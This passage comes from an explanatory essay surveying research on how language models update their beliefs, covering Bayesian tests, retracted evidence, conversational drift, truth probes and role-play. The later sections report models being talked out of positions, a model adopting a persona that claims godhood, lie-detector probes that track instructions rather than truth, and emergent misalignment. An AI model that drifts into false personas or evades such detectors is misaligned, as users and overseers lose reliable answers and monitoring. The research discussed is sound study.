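Given the text "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", a pre-trained model will probably continue with "Polish". Nobody trained it on this task, and its weights don't change while it reads. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this ability, called in-context learning, as a by-product of predicting ordinary documents. The sentences of a document usually have something in common. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this hidden common feature a concept. An ideal predictor doesn't know which concept lies behind a text, so it averages over all of them:

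p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over the possible concepts, and the last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. Suppose that one in ten documents of this kind lists people's nationalities and the rest list their occupations, and that each example of a nationality is three times as likely in a nationality list as in an occupation list. The probability that this document lists nationalities starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 after one, two, three and four examples. Although the model has learned nothing about Marie Curie, "Polish" becomes more likely with each example because the document is more likely to be a list of nationalities.

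Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor's favourite continuation becomes the right one as the number of examples grows. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model predicts its training text perfectly, and a mixture of hidden Markov models produced that text. (In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes step by step, and the current state determines how likely each token is.)
- The concept behind the prompt also occurs in the training text.
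- A separator, such as a line break, divides the examples, and it is not much more common under one concept than under another.
- Each example begins in roughly the way that text after a separator begins in the training documents.
- Under the right concept, every token and every change of state has at least some probability.

The right concept must also be distinguishable from its rivals, which is harder when the prompt is a string of examples, because it doesn't read like ordinary text. In a real biography, "German" is followed by an occupation, and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi", where the next example begins. Each jump between examples adds an error, which the information in each example has to outweigh. If it does, the weight of every rival concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If some concepts are too similar for that, longer examples still reduce the expected error.

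The team also trained small networks on artificial documents with concepts of this kind. The networks learned in context, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the idea by giving a Bayesian account of in-context learning in the kind of large models people use.

None of this implies that a chatbot conditionalizes as Ruth should. The proof is about an ideal predictor, which a real model may approximate poorly. The inference is also about what sort of document the model is reading. A model that makes this inference well could conclude that the Norvane announcement belongs to a collection of hoaxes, and keep predicting "Lind" for that reason. We need experiments to find out whether a model's credences about Norvane change as they should.

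### Comparing the change with the model's own likelihoods

One test is to compare how far a model's credence moves with how far the model's other probabilities imply that it should move. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, built a measure on this comparison, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In one of their cases, a speaker who has been discussing literature begins to name a favourite author, and the model gives one probability to "Jane Austen" and another to "William Shakespeare". The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that remark from someone who favours Austen, divided by its probability from someone who favours Shakespeare. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' theorem then says:

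log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

The left side is the observed change, and the right side is the expected change. The researchers take every number from the model. They measure the likelihoods in separate runs from the prior and posterior odds, by putting the author's name first and reading off the probability of the remark.

Suppose the model starts with even odds between the two authors and finds the remark four times as probable from an admirer of Austen as from an admirer of the other author. The odds for Austen should rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8 if we ignore all other authors. The expected change in log odds is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model moves only to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, the observed change is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is half the expected change.

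The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed changes across 6,460 combinations, each made up of two options, a piece of evidence and an earlier stretch of conversation. A correlation ignores the overall scale of the changes, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed against expected changes, which is 1 for a perfect Bayesian. The table gives results for the largest model they tested in each of five families. The last column applies the slope to the worked case, where the right answer is 0.80.

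| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Changes in the expected direction | Credence in Austen at that slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% | 0.61 |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% | 0.63 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% | 0.66 |

Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size. But every model updated its beliefs less than half as much as its own likelihoods implied, and even the best model updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

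Part of the shortfall may come from the method. The likelihood is the probability of one exact wording, which depends on much besides its meaning. This adds noise to the expected changes, which flattens the slope. Imran and colleagues found a lower slope where the wording of the evidence was less probable, which fits this explanation, but they leave the cause open. They tested only pre-trained models, none larger than about 15 billion parameters.

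A high score shows that a model's probabilities agree with one another across separate runs, but not that its likelihoods are sensible. A model that wrongly associated social observers with Shakespeare, and moved towards Shakespeare accordingly, would score just as well.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) later applied the coefficient to games in which players have incomplete information, comparing the beliefs that models state with beliefs read from their activations. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs changed in a much more Bayesian way than the stated ones, so a test that relies on stated probabilities may underrate a model. Updating became less Bayesian as the games went on.

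The order of the evidence also affects models' answers, though it makes no difference under conditionalization. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models had to decide over three rounds whether to convict. The large models' probabilities correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply, and instructions to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect. The large models could accurately follow an explicitly non-Bayesian rule when the prompt described it, so they don't seem to be generally unable to follow a rule for updating.

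### Letting a model supply its own data

Another test doesn't require likelihoods. Suppose we show a model the results of 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin and ask for the probability of heads on the next toss. We then have the model generate 25 more tosses and ask again. We repeat this second step many times, starting from the same 50 tosses, and average the new answers. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the average should equal the first answer. This is the martingale property again, which requires the expected later credence to equal the present one.

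Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, designed so that their order is irrelevant. After 50 results, the company asks a model to fill in the other 50, repeats this many times, and uses the average to decide whether to continue. If the model's forecast for a patient depends on whether it fills in that patient first or last, the company has no single forecast to act on. Falck and colleagues call such a change, when it is systematic, an introspective hallucination, because the model changes its predictions merely by querying itself.

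The tests compared models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4, with a simple Bayesian program that went through the same procedure on artificial data. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian program's range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coin biases. Failures became common when the models generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

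The results on long sequences are weaker evidence against Bayesian learning than they seem. Suppose a model approximates Bayesian learning well but has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, for instance by switching to some other kind of text. It then has a 22% chance of going astray at least once over 25 steps, and a 63% chance over 100. Falck and colleagues make this point and therefore rely mainly on short sequences.

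They also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate as they saw more tosses. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than the Bayesian program, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to matching the program.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the failures they found rule out only one kind of Bayesian learning, in which the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. A model that suspects a person made up the list of tosses could coherently give different forecasts for the next toss and for later ones, because people who invent random sequences tend to switch between heads and tails too often. The results don't refute Xie and colleagues' theory, which is about text in which order matters, but they do show that the models failed to treat the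 data as the task required.

Passing the martingale test doesn't show that a forecaster updates correctly. For example, a forecaster might start with a credence of 0.5 in heads and move 10% of the way towards each new result. If the results are generated from her own credences, her credence stays the same on average, so she has the martingale property. But her credence is 0.495 after heads then tails, and 0.505 after tails then heads. A Bayesian who thinks the order is irrelevant would have the same credence in both cases. A forecaster who ignores the coin and always says 0.5 would also pass.

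Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can do much better if their training prepares them for the task. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained one on sequences of zeros and ones. For each sequence, a program chose the probability of a one uniformly at random, then used it to generate the digits. The researchers later gave the network 32 digits, 5 of them ones, let it continue the sequence many times, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of those shares closely matched the exact Bayesian posterior, which has a mean of about 0.18. When the prompt was empty, the distribution was about uniform, like the prior.

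This procedure reveals more than a single forecast does. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone with no idea of its bias both give heads a probability of 0.5. After ten heads in a row, the first person still says 0.5, but the second says 0.92 if she began with all biases equally likely. Aswadi and colleagues can tell such beliefs apart before any tosses, because the first person's imagined sequences would all contain about half heads, while the share of heads in the second person's would vary widely.

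### Answering the same question again and again

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted the martingale test from coin tosses to multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. They told Llama 3.1 8B to write a long series of answers to one question, one letter per line, and recorded the probability of each letter at every step. They call this prompted predictive resampling. The model sees no new evidence, only its own previous answers, so its average probabilities should stay the same.

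On a question from a common-sense test, the averages shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this early shift to the burn-in period of a statistical simulation, the results of which researchers discard. The violation that Falck and colleagues found may therefore be largely temporary in this setting. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The probabilities in a particular series could still change in ways that are predictable from its earlier answers.

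The researchers describe the settled state as the model's true belief, which it fails to reach immediately. Their accuracy figures are evidence against this. The first row of the table gives the model's accuracy when it answers the question directly, and the other rows give its accuracy when the researchers took the answer from the frequencies in long series.

| How Llama 3.1 8B answers | TinyMMLU (mixed subjects) | AI2-ARC (science) | CommonsenseQA |
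|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| By repeated answering | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| By repeated answering, after five sample answers | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

If the settled probabilities were the model's real beliefs, those beliefs would be much less accurate than its direct answers. It seems more likely that the unusual instruction disturbs the first few answers and the model then repeats their pattern. The last row supports this explanation. There, the researchers first asked the question five times in the ordinary way and put those answers into the prompt. The series then drifted much less and was as accurate as direct answering.

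### Predicting the change from the starting belief

Models also change their credences as they reason, and the martingale property applies there too. If a model that leans towards "yes" at the start nearly always ends up more convinced, it could have been more confident from the beginning. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this tendency belief entrenchment and measure it with a regression:

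change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a model's belief rises by 0.05 more on average on questions where it starts at 0.8 than on questions where it starts at 0.3. A Bayesian's score should be zero.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, in three domains: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for contested opinions. These figures are for single steps of reasoning,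 so the effect can build up. Telling the models to think critically made hardly any difference overall.

Measurement error could distort these scores, but it would mostly lower them. If the judge scores a starting belief too high, the measured change from it will be too low by the same amount. Suppose a model never changes its mind, and a tenth of the variation in its measured starting beliefs is noise that affects only the first measurement. The expected score is then −0.1. Noise in the starting belief therefore can't explain the positive scores, and if anything it hides some of the entrenchment. It does make negative scores hard to interpret. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none significantly, so they could all be noise. The three exceptions with step-by-step reasoning are odder, because they all came from paper reviews where the model was instructed to keep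 its first view, and one would expect the highest scores there.

A different worry is that GPT-4o, the judge, may have mistaken firmer wording for stronger belief. People tend to write conclusions more firmly than opening remarks, and models may do the same, so scores could rise without any change in belief. Other judges, two of them human, agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations between 0.72 and 0.88), but all the judges could have been responding to the same change in tone.

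A positive score can also result from poor starting credences, even when the updating is correct. The martingale property concerns the change that a thinker expects given her own credences, while the score uses the changes that actually occur over many questions. For example, an overly timid forecaster might give 0.6 to events that happen 90% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 10% of the time. If she conditionalizes perfectly as evidence arrives, her higher credences will mostly rise and her lower ones will mostly fall, so her score will be positive.

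A score of zero doesn't guarantee that a model revises its beliefs correctly either. A model that never changed its credences would score zero, and so would one that lowered every credence by 0.1, because the constant in the regression would absorb the change.

He and colleagues found some evidence that the score is related to accuracy. Among the forecasting set-ups, those with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. When the score was near zero, the Brier penalty was slightly below 0.25, the penalty for always saying 0.5, but at a score of 0.04 it was already above 0.25. They could not establish such a link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are erratic. They studied models' own reasoning and left to future work how models respond to new evidence they find themselves.

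### Calculating the answer

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small, and many made the models answer without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) examines how much the results improve when models can reason or run code. One test is the game of twenty questions, played with animals. In another, ProteinWorld, the model classifies an imaginary protein. A program makes up the classes, the experiments and the probabilities that connect them, so the model can't answer from memory. The model receives a prior, chooses experiments, sees the results and gives a probability for each class after every round. The researchers compare these probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer, using a measure that penalizes a model most for nearly ruling out a class that is still plausible under the exact calculation.

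Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. When the problem had no closed-form solution, models that could run code closely approximated the right answer. So some language models can now update in a Bayesian way. Given Ruth's credences about Lind and the ferries, a reasoning model should easily reach 0.8.

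But in these classification problems the researchers supply the prior, and the model only has to work out what follows from it. When a user pastes in the Norvane announcement, nobody tells the model how likely a sale was before the announcement. A student who can solve the Bayesian problems in a textbook may still overreact to the news, because she doesn't treat it as a Bayesian problem. The tests by Imran and colleagues and by He and colleagues come closer to measuring this everyday updating, and models did worse on them.

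### Taking evidence back

A user can also withdraw evidence. Suppose a user tells a model that Lind runs Norvane according to both a press release and the official company register, and later says to disregard the press release. The model should still believe that Lind runs the company, but it should drop that belief if the press release was the only source.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave problems of this form to ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and every model correctly chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement about priority and asks again. The answer should stay the same in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, and change in the rest. The team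 made similar problems from bAbI, a set of short stories in which the reader keeps track of changing facts, and from FOLIO and ProofWriter, two collections of logic puzzles. The table gives average accuracy, and the figures in brackets are for models that reasoned briefly before their second answer.

| Problems | Before withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
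| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 47% (75%) | 93% (92%) |
| bAbI | 76% | 65% (80%) | 56% (80%) |
| FOLIO | 63% | 31% (54%) | 81% (81%) |
| ProofWriter | 53% | 29% (41%) | 42% (58%) |

On three of the four sets, the models were much worse at keeping an answer than at changing it. They often seemed to treat the loss of one reason for a conclusion as a reason against it. In some of the written reasoning, for example, once a candidate had lost priority, the model left it out and compared only the others. The models varied widely. Qwen3 14B kept the right candidate only 17% of the time, compared with 91% for Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama scored only 16% on the corresponding FOLIO puzzles.

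The models may also have been responding to a social cue, because someone who withdraws a statement and immediately repeats the question seems to expect a different answer. Instructions to review the remaining evidence should have countered this, but in five of the models they raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same.

In AGM terms, the user is asking for a contraction, which means giving up a belief while removing no more than necessary. Where B has the highest score, the model can keep its belief that B should be chosen, because keeping it doesn't bring back the claim that B has priority. Dropping it would give up too much. Where A has the highest score, the model must give up another belief too, because the rule, the scores and the choice of B together imply that B has priority. It should give up the choice of B, since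 the rule and the scores are firmer.

Contraction can't get her to A, though, because it only removes beliefs. To reach A, she has to assume that nobody has priority unless the prompt says so, and then apply the second half of the rule. The changing cases therefore require more than AGM contraction, but the models usually did better on them. Hedden's rule that you should believe whatever your current evidence supports describes the whole task more simply. This is difficult for a language model because the withdrawn sentence stays in its context, along with the answer it gave based on that sentence.

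### Training models to update better

Instructions helped the models that Park and colleagues tested only a little, but training helped a lot. They fine-tuned five of the models on examples of withdrawn evidence, separately for each set of problems. When the task was to choose a candidate, accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same rose by an average of 45 percentage points, and Qwen3 14B went from 17% to nearly 100%. They also gave the other problems to models trained only on choosing candidates, to see whether the skill carried over.

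| Test problems | Gain from training on the same kind of problem | Gain from training only on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 32 points | 6 points |
| FOLIO | 36 points | 6 points |
| ProofWriter | 53 points | 2 points |

The gains in the last column are small and uneven. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on two of the three sets. Most of what the models learned was probably specific to the form of the problems, rather than a general habit of checking what evidence is left.

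A second approach is to train a model to imitate an ideal Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies three versions of the open model Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights. A simulated traveller has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the traveller wanted. One version had no special training, another was trained on the flights the traveller chose, and the third was trained on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

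The version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time. The version trained on the traveller's real choices agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained one did little better than chance. Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though the guesses are sometimes wrong, probably because the right answer in early rounds depends on preferences that nobody could yet know. Training on the right answers therefore rewards lucky guesses, while the program's recommendation is the best that the evidence allows. But the comparison favours the Bayesian version, since it measures agreement with the program that version was trained on.

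The models' activations provide better evidence. Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the activations of both trained versions, and the probes were more accurate on the Bayesian one. They then altered the activations to represent a particular preference, such as a strong liking for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied that it should. The Bayesian version got this right 77% of the time and the other version 52%, which is about chance. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect.

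They also used the decoded beliefs to calculate the best flight exactly. For the Bayesian version, this barely raised agreement with the program, from 84% for the model's own recommendations to 86%. For the other version, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had information about the traveller that it wasn't using. This is a mild case of the problem Wu describes, in which a system has the right probability but doesn't act on it. Training on Bayesian recommendations reduced that problem and improved the beliefs.

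The trained versions gave equally good recommendations when the researchers changed the order of the earlier rounds. But Tsvilodub and colleagues ran all of these tests on the same flight task, so their results don't show that a model trained this way would react any better to news about Norvane.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B directly for coherence, without a Bayesian teacher. The goal was for the first answers in a series to have the same probabilities as the later ones. They trained only on questions from CommonsenseQA, but the drift also fell sharply on the science and mixed-subject questions. This is the clearest case of a gain that carried over, though only to other multiple-choice questions. Llama's accuracy hardly changed compared with direct answering. Its confidence matched its accuracy better on all three question sets when the prompt included five sample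 answers, but the match got worse on two of them when the prompt included only one. The researchers warn that the method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

Better updating can't make up for a bad prior. Tsvilodub and colleagues' Bayesian program considers only four features of a flight, so it could never learn that a traveller avoids a particular airline, however many choices it was given. A model that imitates the program perfectly has the same limitation. *Position* presents this dependence on the prior as an advantage for networks that learn Bayesian prediction from artificial datasets, because whoever writes the program that generates the data chooses the prior and can build in what they know about the subject.

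Even then, the network may not end up with the prior its designers intended. Aswadi and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that a network trained on only a few artificial tasks behaves as though no others were possible, but that with enough variety in its training tasks, it comes to treat new tasks of the same general type as possible too.

Nobody chooses an ordinary chatbot's prior, which comes from an enormous amount of text and several rounds of tuning. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a ferry sale under Lind only because its training text included many dramatic stories about new chief executives, it will be too confident of a sale even if it conditionalizes correctly. Aswadi and colleagues' method can recover a network's prior about a coin because a long series of imagined tosses reveals the coin's bias. No such series exists for whether Norvane will sell its ferries, because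 that is a single event.

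## Why do a model's answers shift over a long conversation?

Suppose a user talks to a model for an hour about how ruthless Tomas Lind is. The model calls a ferry sale likely at the start and almost certain by the end, though neither side has brought up any new facts. When researchers give a model explicit evidence, they can often calculate how far its credence should move. But a long conversation mixes evidence with argument, flattery, fiction and repetition, so it is hard to tell how much the answer should have changed, or even whether the model has changed its mind.

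### How far the answers move

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after four activities. In a debate, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind, using a single technique such as facts or appeals to empathy. Both activities concerned moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In the other two, a model either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the same topics on the web, then answered 51 political survey questions.

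The researchers recorded which of two opposed statements the model chose and what it did in tasks where an action implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed, with the percentage of actions that changed in brackets.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion (facts) | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
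| GPT-5 | 54.7 (40.6) | 72.7 (43.3) | 13.5 (10.1) | 1.7 (9.9) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 (40.0) | 27.2 (37.8) | 18.4 (17.8) | 10.6 (14.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 (17.8) | 24.4 (19.4) | 6.7 (15.6) | 5.3 (10.8) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 (23.9) | 37.8 (25.0) | 12.2 (9.1) | 10.1 (8.1) |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 (23.3) | 10.8 (24.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 (25.6) | 9.5 (23.6) |

Under persuasion, models' stated answers changed mostly in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing for longer. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, a debate moved its rating an average of 29 points against its initial position.

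Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a model that becomes more cautious after a warning has arguably learned something. The team chose unsafe requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Claude often refused, and its refusals tended to convince its partner that the request was harmful.

The percentages also count every changed answer, including those a model would have changed if someone had just asked it twice. After GPT-5 read conservative texts, the conservative share of its answers rose by 7.2 percentage points, and after it read progressive texts, that share fell by 1.4. On average, its answers moved a net 4.3 points towards the politics of the text, but 13.5% of them changed, so roughly a third of the changed answers must have moved the other way.

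Geng and colleagues tested whether particular arguments caused the shifts by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a smaller set of texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, with or without 200 relevant sentences. DeepSeek's results had no clear pattern. The researchers suspect that a text's general framing matters more than what it says about the question. This is plausible for Grok, but their method finds sentences that resemble the question, so it could miss a persuasive argument about gun control that never mentions guns.

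Newer models have moved much less in some tests. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. The groups included three versions of GPT-5.6. Between 92% and 97% of the models' final choices matched their first. Their tone was much easier to change. With friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile instructions.

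The contrast with GPT-5 doesn't prove that newer models are firmer, because Qian's models could see their own first answers during the debate, which may have encouraged consistency, and the questions weren't selected for disagreement between the models. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) did find a difference between models under the same conditions. Over 20 rounds of debate about the causes of climate change, GPT-6 Luna with no assigned position moved by an average of about 0.1 points or less on a scale from 0 to 6. The older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved by 0.6 to 0.9 points, away from the view that humans are the main cause.

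### When "true" and "false" change places inside the model

An answer can change while a model's internal representation of the facts stays the same, so Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at activations as well as answers. Their paper, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studies Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They checked the results by hand. Some questions were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the subject of a particular conversation.

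For each question, they gave Gemma both possible answers in turn and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe on the general questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Because Gemma didn't have to choose an answer, they could also see how it represented the one it wouldn't have given.

The researchers' first probe failed an easy test in which a user declares "opposite day" and asks for the reverse of every real answer. After this short exchange, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned to detect the answer expected of the model, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on answers from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, so that it had to find a direction that separates true from false in both.

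They summarized the second probe's readings with a margin score:

margin = Σ [score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer]

The margin is a sum over all the questions in a set. Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 for the question "Do you experience qualia?", meaning conscious experiences. The researchers count "No" as correct, so this question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become 1 and 4, the question adds −3, because the probe now scores "Yes" as more factual than "No".

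They then put existing conversations into Gemma's context as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which are supposed centres of energy in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma gave the correct answer.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
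|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe's readings changed in the same way. The margin for general facts stayed positive, but the margins for consciousness and chakras became negative. The chakra results are more convincing because some philosophers would dispute the "correct" answers about consciousness. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

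### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that something in the conversation changed Gemma's beliefs, as an argument might change a person's. If so, the new beliefs should last until the conversation includes a better argument, and they should carry over when Gemma is asked to speak from a different point of view.

Gemma may instead have taken on a role. The conversation contains replies from someone who believes in chakras, and Gemma continues as that character. If so, its answers should change quickly when the speaker changes. They should also stay normal on subjects where the character has ordinary opinions, such as whether sound travels in a vacuum.

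Another possible explanation is that the probe stopped measuring truth. It may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as what the speaker would say, and the two diverged during the conversation. If so, a better probe should still find a difference between true and false answers. But this can explain only the internal readings. Gemma's answers about chakras also changed, and that needs one of the other two explanations.

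Lampinen and colleagues ran several variations that help to choose between them:

- Two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one on each side. The probe's readings flipped back and forth as Gemma took each part.
- The user asks for a science-fiction story, and the model writes one. A story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.
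- Gemma has the consciousness conversation itself, with the user's side nearly unchanged. The result was similar to the replayed version.
- After the chakra conversation, the user says that it was an evaluation, and the model criticizes its own replies. The readings moved back towards the correct answers but didn't fully recover.

The argument is the best evidence that the model is playing a role. A person weighing a case may waver, but she doesn't become convinced of whichever side she is speaking for and then change back at the next line. The partial recovery after a single critical exchange also fits role-playing, although a believer who accepted the criticism might recover too.

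The stories show that merely reading about conscious machines isn't enough to cause the shift. They don't show whether the model is playing a role or has changed its mind, because a sensible reader wouldn't take a story as evidence. The replayed conversations are even less informative. The researchers consider them consistent with role-play because Gemma was only imitating a conversation it hadn't produced. But a model's only record of a conversation is the transcript, so it would probably respond to a replayed argument much as it would to a live one, whether it was playing a role or being persuaded.

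Lampinen and colleagues prefer the role-play explanation to one based on belief. They note that they tested few conversations, that asking a question may itself change the role, and that they don't know what mechanism causes the shift. They measured activations after an answer was already in the context, so those measurements can't show that the measured state causes the answers. In a separate test, they altered activations before Gemma answered, in a direction that normally makes it say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same change made it say "no" more often.

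Siahkamari and colleagues also found that a model's stated opinion can shift without any argument. They asked each model for its own opinion before a debate on the causes of climate change began. Models instructed to argue that humans cause climate change rated that view 5.9 out of 6 on average, while those instructed to argue for natural causes rated it 2.6. When GPT-6 Luna was instructed to argue for natural causes or to be neutral, its ratings generally drifted back towards human causes during the debate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point, that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

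### A better probe

None of the variations can show whether the model is playing a role or the probe is faulty, because a probe that detects what the speaker would say should also flip during the argument. There was already reason to suspect the probes, since *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe's reading often changes in response to text that should make no difference to whether a sentence is true.

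von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this problem directly. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the sun goes round the earth. They then placed a true answer and a false answer after the same persona instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by noticing which instructions the model had. Their measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a probe rates a random true answer above a random false one, with 0.5 for guessing. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight existing probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90.

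Many of the probes turned out to track whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, and each probe compared "(13)" with "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6. Seven of the eight probes gave a higher score to "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested format.

The team then trained a probe partly on examples in which the model was told to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the personas in Llama and at least 0.90 in the other two models, including Gemma 3 27B, where Lampinen and colleagues saw the representations of true and false swap. So Gemma can still represent the facts in a usable form while playing a persona that denies them.

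This strengthens the third explanation but doesn't settle what happened in the chakra conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on reversed answers, and it still flipped. The results may differ because of the conversations, since von Klinski and colleagues set up their personas with a short instruction and asked a single question. A next test would be to apply von Klinski and colleagues' probe to the chakra conversation. If it still separated true from false answers there, the role would be affecting what Gemma says more than what it represents as true.

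### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

Another way to tell whether a model is playing a role or stating a belief is to challenge it and see whether it backs down. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They created 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light, and others on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

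The researchers gave some models a persona using only a prompt or a series of biographical questions and answers. They lightly fine-tuned others on 300 answers in character, or used a longer process called Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

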